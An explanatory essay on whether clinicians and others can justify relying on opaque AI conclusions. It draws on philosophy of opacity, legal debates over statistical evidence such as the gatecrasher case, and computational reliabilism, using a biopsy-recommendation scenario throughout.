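# Whether the conclusions of opaque AI systems can be justified to the clients and experts who rely on them

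## What makes an AI conclusion opaque, and who has to rely on it

Professionals in medicine, law, finance and science increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that give a conclusion without the grounds for it. Software classifies a tumour, scores a loan application or predicts how a protein folds, and the people who then have to act often cannot explain the result. An AI system's conclusion is *opaque* when the people relying on it cannot survey or understand its grounds. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can properly act on an opaque conclusion, including whether it is reasonable to believe it and what people who act on it owe to those who ask them why.

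Suppose AI software at a hospital marks a small region on a patient's scan and recommends a biopsy, the removal of a tissue sample for examination under a microscope. The radiologist sees nothing there that she would have flagged herself, and no one at the hospital can say what in the scan led to the recommendation. The radiologist still has to decide whether to follow it, her colleagues have to agree to the procedure, and the patient has to consent. A biopsy hurts and carries some risk, but missing a cancer can do far more harm.

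It is not obvious why that last fact should trouble anyone, since people take drugs whose mechanism they could not describe and fly in aircraft they could not repair. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, traces the worry to the human practice of explaining and justifying actions, especially decisions. His example is a system that rejects a credit card application without giving further grounds. An applicant who asks "why?" wants an explanation of how the rejection came about, but she also wants a justification, meaning reasons that show it to be acceptable. Without a justification, she cannot rule out that the system used the wrong criteria, such as marking her down for being a foreigner. The patient can ask the same question, but as a *client*, a person who relies on a professional's advice, whereas the applicant is a *decision subject*, a person about whom an institution decides.

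Müller argues that people demand some justification for decisions, but how much depends on the stakes. They demand a great deal in a court of law or where safety is at issue, and less in much of ordinary life. He therefore does not conclude that every step must be visible. Humans are not especially good at meeting the demand either, and he mentions the charge by John Zerilli and colleagues that critics of opaque machines apply a double standard. The charge has some merit, since a radiologist who says that a shadow "looks wrong" cannot list the operations of her own visual system. Müller asks only that the people who use a system be able to explain the decisions they base on it, not that the system explain its own reasoning.

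### Defining opacity

The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines it relative to an agent X and a time t. A process is epistemically opaque to X at t if and only if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly those that bear on whether its output deserves belief. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

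The two indices make opacity relative to a person and a time. The same software can be opaque to the patient and less so to the engineer who built it, or opaque this year and less so in ten years. What counts as relevant can also vary from person to person. Humphreys gives the example of mathematical proof, where one reader needs a certain step as part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to include.

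*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) tightens this definition by reading the relevant elements as the steps of an argument that leads from premises to the output. Knowing those steps means having access to them and being able to survey them. A process is then opaque to a person at a given time when she lacks access to, and cannot survey, "all of the steps of the justification". The definition joins the two conditions with "and", but in their discussion Durán and Formanek treat either failure as sufficient. A person may lack access because the machine generates and discards steps faster than she can follow. Or she may have every step in front of her and still be unable to check them all, since a justification is surveyable only if it is finite in length and someone can check it in finite time. They borrow the idea of surveyability from Thomas Tymoczko's work on the four-colour theorem,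 whose proof needed a computer to examine more than a thousand configurations.

Durán and Formanek's example of a process that is not opaque is a tiny program that prints "hello world", written in machine code by someone who knows the processor's circuits. She can justify each step, and she may take the result of a component she already understands as given. Justifying the steps of a larger program this way would take too long for any human, so they accept Humphreys's view that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to people.

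Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, thinks both definitions are too narrow and gives a good counterexample. In it, a super-scientist, Susan, has checked every computation in a simulation. She knows that a variable exceeded 1 at some step and that certain other variables had certain values one step earlier. She may still not grasp that the second fact is the reason for the first, or be able to say what would have happened had one of those values been different. She can therefore survey the whole justification without understanding the outcome. Beisbart concludes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

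This seems the better measure for the radiologist. She wants to know why the software marked this region and whether a slightly different shadow would have changed its recommendation, but nobody expects her to check the arithmetic. The older definitions are still useful because anyone who uses them has to say to whom the process is opaque, when, and with respect to which justification.

### Secrecy, lack of training and complexity

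Different things can keep people from knowing the grounds of an output. The usual list comes from Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper, *How the machine "thinks"*, which separates secrecy, lack of technical training, and complexity that exceeds human reasoning. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an essay on the history of the idea, identifies Burrell's opacity of complexity as a variant of Humphreys's notion of opacity, and adds that a sensible policy must consider the source of the opacity.

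The simplest source of opacity is secrecy. The manufacturer of the scan software may know which data it used and which features of an image raise the score, but keep both as trade secrets. Müller calls this "shallow" opacity because the party in power could find the reasons and share them if it wanted to. Another source is lack of training. Even with the complete code and documentation, the radiologist may not understand how the software reached its score, because she trained in medicine and not in machine learning. The patient, who has training in neither, is in a harder position.

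Complexity also keeps developers from understanding how a system reaches its conclusions. Müller calls this "standard" opacity and stresses that it depends on what experts could find out through research, as well as on what they know now. (His "deep" opacity concerns what data might someday reveal about people, which matters mostly for privacy.) In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) describes the same condition in terms of both the algorithm's many interacting parts and the limited capacities of the people examining it. Durán holds that on either description, people lack a proper justification for the output.

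Disclosure removes secrecy and teaching makes up for users' lack of training, but neither helps much with complexity. All three problems can be present at once in the biopsy case, so a hospital that gains access to the manufacturer's files may still be unable to understand them, because its staff lack the training or the network is too complex. A vendor can also wrongly blame complexity, saying that nobody understands the network when the hospital has asked for something the vendor does know, such as which patients' scans it used to train the network.

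### Why an open network can still be unintelligible

Most opaque conclusions come from neural networks, which are long calculations. A medical scan, for example, enters the network as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. Each unit, or "neuron", in the first layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own stored factors, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results. The final result is a score, which the software turns into "biopsy" or "no biopsy". Engineers don't choose the weights by hand but use a training procedure that adjusts them in small steps, over a great many example scans, to reduce the network's errors. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

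Duede (2022) observes in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that a neural network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, because anyone with the file can inspect every weight, even if there are billions. He nonetheless calls the network's logic largely "semantically unintelligible".

One obstacle is the number of calculations. A person doing one multiplication a second, without sleep, would take about 32 years to do a billion. This fits Durán and Formanek's definition of unsurveyability.

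The other obstacle, which would remain even for somebody with unlimited patience, is that the individual operations have no meaning of their own. In a simple scoring rule that adds so many points for each millimetre of a lesion's diameter and so many for each decade of the patient's age, every number refers to something in the patient, and a doctor can argue about whether age is weighted too heavily. A network's weights generally don't refer to anything so definite. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated kinds of feature, and that larger parts such as whole layers do not provide natural units either. A single concept may also be spread over many neurons. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) gives the example of "three-armed spiral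 galaxy", which a network may distribute over many neurons that each carry parts of other concepts too. So there is usually no single neuron that detects the suspicious edge.

A network may also learn features and methods that are unfamiliar to the people who use it. Sharkey and colleagues recount that image models have identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them, and that a small network learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, which researchers recognised only afterwards. The recommendation in the biopsy case might rest on the texture of the tissue or on some trace of the scanner, and the radiologist cannot tell which from a list of weights.

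Neural networks differ in this respect from the simulations for which philosophers first defined opacity. A climate scientist cannot follow her model's computations, but Beisbart shows that she can still explain why it yields a certain rise in sea level. She cites the starting conditions and the dynamics written into the model, and adds that the program solves the equations well enough. The scan network's output cannot be explained this way, because nobody wrote equations about tissue into the network. Susan's predicament, which is a thought experiment when applied to simulations, therefore comes close to describing the actual situation with the network.

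It is uncertain how permanent this opacity is. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what the parts of a network do, has made progress. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers became able to extract recognisable features from models with billions of parameters in mid-2024. They still open their survey by admitting that people do not understand how neural networks work. It therefore seems safer to say that these systems are opaque to everyone at present than that they must always be.

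Many current systems also write out reasons in words. A language model, a network trained on text, can accompany the score with a short paragraph saying that the region has an irregular edge and was absent from last year's scan, so a biopsy is advisable. This gives the radiologist a few claims in her own vocabulary, which she can check by looking at the edge again and fetching last year's scan. But the network itself is no easier to understand. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of explanation methods, individual neurons cannot directly explain a language model's predictions or its reasoning, and Sharkey and colleagues caution against assuming that human-sounding text comes from human-like thinking. The stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the recommendation.

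### Who asks for a justification

In the biopsy case the demand for a justification arises in three relations, and an answer that serves in one may fail in another.

The radiologist first has to satisfy herself that the software's conclusion is justified. She sees nothing wrong on the scan, but the software's output indicates otherwise, so she needs a reason to change her mind. Duede gives medical diagnosis as a case where opacity matters, because there can be reasonable doubt about whether a decision is justified if the person making it cannot explain why the model prompts that decision and not another. Still, when she has only herself to satisfy, she may draw on things she could hardly put into words, such as a sense, built up over months, of when the software tends to be right.

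That is not enough for her colleagues, who have the same training, have looked at the same scan, and may disagree. "I have learned to go along with it" gives a second radiologist almost nothing to examine. A justification offered to a colleague has to be something the colleague can test.

Most medical conclusions are already opaque to the patient, whether or not a computer is involved, because she lacks the training to assess their grounds. Ordinarily, though, the radiologist knows the grounds and could explain them to a colleague, or in simpler terms to the patient if she asked. When the conclusion comes from an opaque AI system, neither the radiologist nor anyone else can explain its grounds to her. Yet she is the one who undergoes the needle procedure, and her consent is supposed to rest on knowing what she agrees to.

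To *rely* on something is to depend on its working, as one relies on a bridge. To *trust*, in the stricter sense, is to depend on an agent who can be held to account, as a doctor can be for carelessness. Philosophers speak of an "extra factor" that turns reliance into trust, and Durán's survey of that debate includes both those who resist the idea of trusting AI systems and those who defend it. In everyday use, "trust" can mean either reliance or trust in this stricter sense. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) argues that the reliability of algorithms gives reasons for trusting the outcomes of medical AI, but by these definitions its argument supports reliance, because a record of accuracy does not make software answerable to anyone.

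The radiologist relies on the software, and the patient trusts the radiologist. If the biopsy proves needless, the patient can hold the radiologist accountable, but not the program. The patient also trusts the radiologist to judge what to rely on. The radiologist needs reasons for that judgement, even if she can say nothing about the program's weights.

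## Reasons and outcomes in the justification of a decision

Suppose the radiologist in the biopsy case cannot make up her mind and tosses a coin. It comes up heads, she orders the biopsy, and the laboratory finds an early cancer. The patient is better off, but the radiologist made the decision badly. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, describes a similar case in which a jury that cannot agree about the evidence flips a coin and convicts a defendant who happens to be guilty. The defendant deserves the penalty, but Thomson holds that the jurors imposed it on him unjustly, since they did not think they had good reason to believe him guilty.

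A well-made decision can also turn out badly. In *Recent Work on the Proof Paradox*, Ross imagines a court that hears many convincing eyewitnesses and no evidence on the other side. If every witness is mistaken or lying, the court will reach a false verdict, but it is arguably entitled to reach it. Similarly, a radiologist may have been right to order a biopsy that found only scar tissue, if the region had an irregular edge and was absent from last year's scan. The laboratory's report did not exist when she decided, so it could not have been among her reasons. Whether she was justified depends on the information she had and how she made the decision.

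### Three kinds of reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason. A *normative* reason favours an action, a *motivating* reason is the consideration in light of which someone acts, and an *explanatory* reason is a fact that explains why she acted. Sometimes one fact fills all three roles, but often it doesn't. A tax on sugary drinks may be justified because it reduces child obesity, while the corrupt minister who introduces it is motivated by the wish to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Othello's motivating reason for killing Desdemona is her supposed infidelity. She is faithful, so infidelity cannot favour the killing, and the fact that he believes the lie explains why he does it.

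In the biopsy case, the irregular edge favours taking a sample. The radiologist may have missed it and acted on the software's recommendation instead. She may have followed the software only because she overruled it last month, missed a cancer and lost confidence in her own judgment. That would explain her decision, though she would never offer it as a reason. If the software was reacting to some trace of the scanner, she did the right thing by luck. The encyclopedia's example of such luck is a person who leaves for an appointment because a stopped clock shows five, when it happens to be five.

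It is harder to say whether the software's recommendation is itself a normative reason, partly because of a dispute over whether facts that nobody could know bear on what a person ought to do. In another of Thomson's examples, which the encyclopedia discusses, flipping your light switch will burn your neighbour through a coincidence no one could foresee. Given all the facts, you ought to leave the switch alone, but given only what you know, you may flip it. A cancer that no human can see on the scan is like the unforeseeable danger to the neighbour. If the software detects it, the radiologist learns from the recommendation that there is a reason she could not have found herself, but not what that reason is.

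### Explanation, justification and the act of justifying

Müller's rejected credit applicant wanted both an explanation and a justification, but a person can have one without the other. An engineer might trace the biopsy recommendation to a mark that the scanner left on the image. That would be an excellent explanation, but it would discredit the recommendation. A second radiologist who has not seen the software's output might find the irregular edge herself. She could then justify the biopsy without explaining anything about the software.

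The philosopher William Alston distinguished being justified in a belief from the activity of justifying it. A child who sees a dog in the garden is justified in believing that there is one, though she could not give an argument for trusting her eyes. Similarly, the radiologist who has learned when to go along with the software may be justified in doing so without being able to explain why. Conversely, if she orders the biopsy on a coin toss and then finds good reasons for it in a textbook, she can justify the procedure to others, but she was not justified in deciding to order it.

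Thomson explains why the activity carries obligations of its own. Alfred knows that Bert holds five of the hundred tickets in a lottery, so he is entitled to be 95 percent confident that Bert will lose. He is not entitled to tell Bert "I know you are going to lose", because Bert might throw his tickets away. A speaker who says "I know" invites the listener to rely on her word. Thomson calls what the listener would lose by relying on a false claim his "potential mistake-loss", and what he would lose by failing to act on a true one his "potential omission-loss". The more the mistake-loss exceeds the omission-loss, the surer the speaker must be that she has a guarantee. A speaker without one can still say "it is highly probable". So even if the radiologist's confidence is justified, it may not entitle her to tell the patient without qualification that the region is cancerous.

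### Justification as acceptance by the recipient

In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) separate explanation from justification much as Müller does, but for them a justification has to make the decision acceptable to the person who receives it. They take this emphasis on the recipient from the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, for whom an argument succeeds by winning its audience's assent. They also adapt the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's classification of kinds of action into four models: technical, norm-oriented, expressive and communicative.

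A technical account appeals to the science behind an algorithm, while a norm-oriented account appeals to legal or moral standards. An expressive account appeals to motives and values, and a communicative account develops as the parties exchange arguments. Each kind of account can explain or justify a decision, and the reasons given may differ between the two uses. If a bank's designers capped loans to comply with a law, citing that law explains the cap. The bank may justify the same cap by citing a norm that nobody had in mind at the time, such as protecting borrowers from debts they cannot afford.

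The case study is university admissions in France. Since 2018 a national platform, Parcoursup, has assigned school-leavers to first-year courses using the Gale-Shapley algorithm, which pairs applicants and courses so that no applicant and course would both prefer each other to the matches they got. Its predecessor often used lotteries to choose between equally good candidates in crowded subjects, until the highest administrative court objected in 2017 that the lotteries had no legal basis. Universities now apply their own criteria, some by hand and some with local algorithms. Rejected and waitlisted candidates file around 23,000 appeals a year with the regional authorities.

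Tajouri and colleagues find that the answers these candidates receive fail on all four models. Technical support describes the algorithm, but applicants want to know which courses are worth applying to. The ministry points out that the system is legal, but applicants complain that a good student deserves the course of her choice. Families find the standard replies impersonal and rarely get the chance to argue with anyone. Publishing the platform's code did not settle the controversy either, because each institution may keep its own rules of deliberation confidential, as *Can everyday AI be ethical* (2018) notes.

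This persuasively explains why people remain dissatisfied. It is less clear that satisfying them would justify the decision, since people often accept bad reasons. Tajouri and colleagues recognise this problem, and imagine a company whose software rejects job applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company says that it hires locally to support the community. An applicant might find that admirable and never learn that the address serves to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse candidates. Something similar seems to happen in admissions to French master's degrees. The regulations forbid selection by grades, but according to a law programme director whom Tajouri and colleagues cite, selectors use grades anyway. The platform then records that the rejected candidate's level was "satisfactory" and that of the successful ones "excellent". A candidate who accepts this explanation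 has been misled about how the selection was made.

Acceptance also varies with things that have no bearing on whether a decision was right. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran three experiments on how just people find algorithmic decisions. The style of explanation mattered mainly when participants could compare several styles. When they saw one style repeatedly, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect of style. How just a decision seems can therefore depend on which other explanations a person has seen.

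People reject good reasons. If eighty excellent applicants compete for fifty places on a course, thirty have to be turned away, and an accurate explanation of why may convince none of them.

A stronger version of the claim in the same paper is that a justification succeeds if the recipient *can* endorse the reasons through reasoned deliberation, even when the outcome goes against her. The test is then whether the reasons are acceptable under scrutiny. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) suggests applying such a test by having whoever offers a justification look for counter-arguments and treat the result as provisional, because new ones can always turn up. On this reading, the patient's agreement is some evidence that the radiologist has given her good reasons, particularly if she asked hard questions first, but it doesn't make the reasons good.

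### A procedure that is right often enough

Another approach is to assess how well the procedure works, regardless of what the recipient thinks. It can draw on John Rawls, who in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) described the criminal trial as an instance of *imperfect procedural justice*. A court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. This standard is independent of the trial, but nobody can design a trial that always meets it. Rawls contrasted trials with dividing a cake, where making the person who cuts take the last piece secures equal shares, and with fair gambling, where any result is just because no standard exists apart from the procedure.

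Diagnosis resembles a criminal trial in that there is a correct answer, since the tissue either is cancerous or isn't, but every method of finding out is sometimes wrong. An outcome-based view of justification goes beyond Rawls's description of such procedures and holds that a decision is justified if it comes from a procedure that is right often enough.

How probable cancer must be to justify a biopsy depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. One can turn Thomson's two kinds of loss into a rough rule, though she does not do so herself. Let *p* be the probability that the region is cancerous, *M* the loss from a needless biopsy and *O* the loss from leaving a cancer alone. The expected loss is (1 − *p*)*M* from ordering the biopsy and *pO* from not ordering it. Ordering the biopsy therefore has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *M*/(*M* + *O*). If missing a cancer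 is twenty times as bad as a needless biopsy, the threshold is 1/21, or just under 5 percent.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred regions of this kind is cancerous, and that the software flags 90 percent of the cancerous regions and 10 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 regions, it will flag 9 of the 10 cancerous ones and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. One in twelve flagged regions, or about 8 percent, is therefore cancerous, which is above the threshold. On the outcome-based view, a biopsy of every flagged region is justified, even though eleven in twelve will find no cancer.

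This view makes sense of the cases at the start of this section. The coin-tossing radiologist got lucky with a bad procedure, while the careful one who finds scar tissue was unlucky despite following a good one. The view also doesn't require anyone to know *why* the software flagged a region, which is partly why it appeals to Durán and other defenders of opaque systems. Durán's computational reliabilism looks for signs of reliability outside the algorithm's inner workings.

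But the error rate describes the procedure as a whole, and the patient may ask what it has to do with her. On the opposing view, people who make a decision about an individual owe her reasons that concern her own case. Ross quotes a version of this from Wasserman, who argued in 1992 that relying on bare statistics demeans a defendant's individuality and autonomy because it ignores his capacity to differ from his associates or from his own past. Similarly, a loan applicant told that most people with her postcode and income default could reply that she has never missed a payment.

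### The gatecrasher

L. Jonathan Cohen devised a case in 1977 in which these two views conflict. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no one can testify whether a particular spectator, A, paid or climbed the fence. The organisers sue A for the price of admission. A civil claimant usually has to show only that his claim is more probable than not, and the probability that A did not pay is 0.501.

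If all that matters is being right more often than wrong, A should lose, and so should every other spectator, since the evidence against each of them is the same. A court that finds against all of them makes 499 mistakes, compared with 501 if it finds for all of them. But finding against all of them would let the organisers collect a thousand admission fees when only 501 people had failed to pay, which Cohen called absurdly unjust.

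The discomfort persists even at much better odds, which counts against blaming it on the narrow margin, as a defender of the outcome-based view might. Pundik (2008), in *Statistical evidence and individual litigants*, compares two football fans sued by the organisers of a match for gatecrashing. The only evidence against the first is that a thousand people attended and a hundred had tickets. The evidence against the second carries the same one-in-ten risk of error, but is not merely a head count. Most people find it right to hold the second fan liable and wrong to hold the first liable. Thomson gives an example with higher odds, in which two men independently fire at a third, one with 95 pellets and the other with five, and a single pellet kills him. There is a 95 percent probability that the pellet came from the first man's gun, but Thomson expects her readers to be uneasy about convicting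 him of murder on that ground.

### Why a bare statistic seems insufficient

Some replies keep the outcome-based view but deny that the probability is so high. Nunn (2015), in *The Incompatibility of Due Process and Naked Statistical Evidence*, recounts David Kaye's suggestion that if the organisers offer only a head count, a court may suspect that better evidence would have hurt their case. Courts might also discount bare statistics to encourage claimants to investigate. These are good points about real trials, but they don't apply to Cohen's case as he describes it, because there is no more evidence to find.

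Thomson herself thinks the head count is inadequate because it has no suitable causal connection with the fact at issue. In her main example, a weaving taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night, and Mrs Smith can show only that six in ten of the cabs in town belonged to Red Cab. If a witness said the cab looked red, the cab's colour would explain what the witness saw. If Red Cab had given its drivers a drunken party that evening, the party would explain why one of its cabs was weaving. Either would be *individualised evidence* because it would be causally connected with this particular accident. Thomson thinks such evidence adds something that would guarantee the conclusion, so that a jury that gets the verdict right has not merely been lucky. She does not claim that it makes the conclusion more probable than statistics do, and she grants that eyewitnesses can be quite unreliable.

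More recent accounts, which Ross surveys, are attempts to say what is missing without relying on causes. One is *sensitivity*, which requires that a court reach a verdict only if it would not have reached it had the verdict been false. The head count fails this test because it would have been equally strong evidence against A if he had paid. David Enoch and co-authors connect this to incentives, since a spectator has little reason to pay if he knows he will be found liable on the same evidence whether or not he does. Martin Smith proposes instead that evidence properly supports a conclusion when the falsity of that conclusion would call for some special explanation. Such an explanation would be needed if a witness reported seeing A climb the fence and A had paid, but not if A merely turned out to be one of the 499 who paid.

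Nunn's objection is about fairness. Once a court has found 502 spectators liable on the same evidence, at least one of them must be innocent, and Nunn argues that evidence that could lead to this result should not count against even the first defendant. But Ross points out that this does not explain the unease about cases with only one culprit and one defendant, like the taxi.

Unlike the head count, the radiologist's software examines the individual case, here this patient's scan, and it would probably have given a different result had the tissue been harmless. That difference matters on most of these accounts. In the illustration above, the software is nine times as likely to flag a cancerous region as a harmless one. A's presence in the seats is equally certain whether he paid or not, so the ratio for the head count is one. The legal scholar Edward Cheng has proposed that courts compare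 the two sides' stories by this kind of ratio. By that measure the flag is evidence about the patient, even though it makes cancer only 8 percent probable and the head count makes A's guilt 50.1 percent probable.

Because the software is opaque, its users may not know which features of a scan it responds to. If it responds to the texture of the tissue, which cancer alters, the flag can be traced to a cancer as the witness's report can be traced to a red cab. But if it responds to the make of scanner, and the hospital uses that scanner mostly for high-risk patients, the flag shows only that this patient belongs to a group in which cancer is common. She is then in the gatecrasher's position without anyone knowing it. Two programs could differ in this way and still have the same error rate on the hospital's patients. Smith's test is also hard to apply to the software, because an engineer may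 regard a flag on a harmless region as one of the expected false alarms, with nothing further to explain.

### The reply that all evidence is statistical

Critics of the demand for individualised evidence argue that all evidence is ultimately statistical. We trust an eyewitness because people who see a cab in good light mostly get its colour right, so a court that relies on her testimony is also relying on a frequency. Thomson concedes that this may be true, but replies that the frequencies then support the causal claim that the cab looked red because it was red, and that we can be more or less sure of such a claim on statistical grounds. Statistics can even be individualised evidence. If the racial make-up of a firm's workforce differs greatly from that of the local population, this suggests an intention to discriminate, which would also explain why the firm turned down a particular applicant.

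Thomson's answer seems right, and it applies to opaque systems. If the software flags cancers at the same rate when testers vary the scanner and the hospital, those statistics are also reason to think that something in the tissue causes the flags.

Another objection is that insisting on individual reasons also harms some people. Richard Eggleston defended the rodeo organisers by arguing that it is also unjust to turn away a claimant who has the odds in his favour. Ross gives cases in which courts have agreed. British courts have held employers liable for asbestos-related disease on statistical evidence of risk, because workers exposed by several employers could not show which exposure made them ill. Some American courts have divided liability for a carcinogenic drug among its manufacturers by market share, because the injured could not tell whose product they had taken. In separate work on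 civil cases, Ross argues that refusing to rely on bare statistics can seriously wrong the person who was harmed. A complete ban on relying on them would therefore be hard to defend, although the gatecrasher case still shows that a favourable frequency is not always enough.

The decision's effect on the person also matters. Ross observes that an individual can act on a hedged belief such as "this is probably so", whereas a court must treat the defendant as liable or let him go. The radiologist is closer to the individual, because a biopsy is a way to find out about this particular patient, and a modest probability can be reason enough to offer her one. A lender that rejects an applicant because of the group she belongs to also acts on a probability, but neither of them learns from the rejection whether she would have repaid.

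## Whether a good track record justifies accepting an unexplained conclusion

A modest probability of cancer can be reason enough to offer a biopsy. It is a further question whether the radiologist may believe the software's output when all she knows in its favour is that it has usually been right. Many people seem to assume that she may. According to *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, people who adopt machine learning despite its opacity implicitly accept *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

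1. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.
2. Some opaque AI systems are reliable.
3. So a person who believes the output of such a system is justified, even if nobody can explain that output.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman defended a version of the first premise in 1979. Conee and Feldman state it more strongly in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, using "if and only if" instead of "if". Much of the premise's appeal comes from cases of perception, such as the child who sees a dog in the garden.

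The second premise rests on the way developers test their systems. Huang and Grote (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that developers set aside part of their data, measure the system's errors on it, and use the result to estimate its errors in use. Developers can get a good estimate without looking inside the network if the test set is large enough and the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones.

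The argument has a gap because its first premise is about the process that produces a belief, while its second is about a piece of software. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out that the process also includes the person who reads the output. They describe a rescue robot whose screen shows "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that there is certainly a door ahead, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another. For the argument to work, the second premise has to be about the radiologist using the software, not just the software.

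### Computational reliabilism

Durán gives the most developed version of the argument. He contrasts two definitions of justified belief in an algorithm's output. On the *transparency* definition, someone must show, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached the output, and the believer must have reasons to think that it did so in that way. On the definition he favours, *computational reliabilism*, a person is justified if and only if the output came from a reliable algorithm. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, which requires people to have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of various "reliability indicators".

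Durán uses "reliability" to mean a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, if and when those cases occur. He stresses that this is more than a track record, since a new thermometer can be reliable before anyone has used it and a broken one may be right three times in a row. A track record is therefore evidence of reliability, which can be stronger or weaker.

Durán sorts the indicators into three types:

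- *Technical performance* includes accuracy, error handling and validation. For example, developers can compare the course of a disease that an algorithm predicts with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of it. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, did badly on this count. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, and it gave patients overdoses of radiation.
- *Computer-based scientific practice* concerns how well an algorithm incorporates what a field already knows. BenevolentAI, a system for finding new uses for drugs, searches a graph of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. Researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for covid-19.
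- *Social construction of reliability* covers debate, testing and replication by the wider community. Favalli and colleagues warned that baricitinib might weaken patients' defences against other viruses. The researchers who had proposed it largely agreed, and further laboratory tests supported their proposal.

No indicator guarantees reliability, and the relative importance of each varies with the context. Durán admits that he has no complete account of how to weigh them when they conflict. He also declines to discuss how an indicator confers reliability. *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado 2024) lists this transmission of warrant among the problems the theory has to solve.

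BenevolentAI is an odd example for a theory that is supposed to work without transparency, because its graph shows which proteins baricitinib acts on and why that might hinder the virus. Durán himself uses it to illustrate justification through transparency. He then imagines a second version, BenevolentAI*, which has no such graph and only analyses data. He says researchers should not believe its proposal "at face value", but only once it fits into a larger body of knowledge and clinical trials have shown its worth. The network that reads the patient's scan is more like this second version. If Durán is right about BenevolentAI*, the output of such a system starts out as a hypothesis to test, and no one may be justified in believing it for some time.

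### The face classifier

Durán's main example of why accuracy is not enough is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people without criminal convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted for them. The network sorted the faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" by features such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth.

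Wu and Zhang reported a score of 0.9540, which Durán takes to mean that the network was right about 95 percent of the time. The score is the probability that the network ranks a random "criminal" photograph above a random "non-criminal" one, not the share of faces it labels correctly, but it is still high. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, about the rate expected from guessing. They meant this to show that the network had not simply memorised the photographs.

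Durán nevertheless denies that the network's output justifies Wu and Zhang in believing that anyone is a criminal. He notes that Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted well, although it was wrong about how the planets move. Developers can also manufacture accuracy by choosing convenient data and settings. His main objection is that the network is not connected to what is known about crime. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and Wu and Zhang drew on neither these nor the psychology of offenders. Showing that the network could sort their photographs does not justify believing that a particular face belongs to a criminal.

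This verdict is hard to disagree with, but it is less clear that a reliabilist can reach it in this way. If the network really did identify criminals correctly 95 percent of the time, over an appropriate range of people, most of its outputs would be true, and it is not obvious why a lack of criminology should matter. A reliabilist could reply that the network does not identify criminals this accurately, because a conviction is an imperfect sign of having committed a crime, and the network may only have learned to tell two collections of photographs apart. Durán also doubts, in a footnote, that the accuracy would hold for a larger and more diverse set of faces. On this reading, a lack of scientific grounding is evidence that a system is less reliable than it looks.

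But Durán seems to want more than a good track record, since he calls both technical performance and scientific grounding necessary. A belief with no scientific backing would then be unjustified, however often the process that produced it was right. One can defend this view, but not while also arguing that a good track record is enough.

Durán also says that transparency would not help here, because Wu and Zhang would be using the network's own functions to justify its output, which is circular. This conclusion seems too strong, because, as he concedes in another note, an explanation of what the network responds to could show that it ignores everything scientifically relevant. Transparency can therefore give people a reason to reject a system's output even when it could not give them a reason to accept it.

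### Medicine's unexplained treatments

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. In 2019, Alex John London defended opaque systems by arguing that medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work, so it would be inconsistent to hold software to a higher standard (as reported in Buijsman 2026, *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*). If the explainable system is less accurate, insisting on explanations will also leave some patients undiagnosed and give others needless tests.

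Medical theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning. This was plausible, but clinical trials eventually showed it was wrong. A radiologist who rejects a well-tested program in favour of one with a plausible explanation could be making the same mistake.

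Medicine accepts some drugs it cannot explain, which is a strong argument against the view that an explanation is always necessary. But the comparison also suggests that software should meet the same standard of evidence as those drugs. Drugs are judged by what happens to the patients who take them, whereas a test on stored scans measures only how often the software's labels match the ones on file. The equivalent of a drug trial would compare patients whose radiologists used the software with patients whose radiologists did not, and count the missed cancers and needless biopsies in each group. Buijsman makes the related point that an accurate system does not guarantee good decisions by the people who use it.

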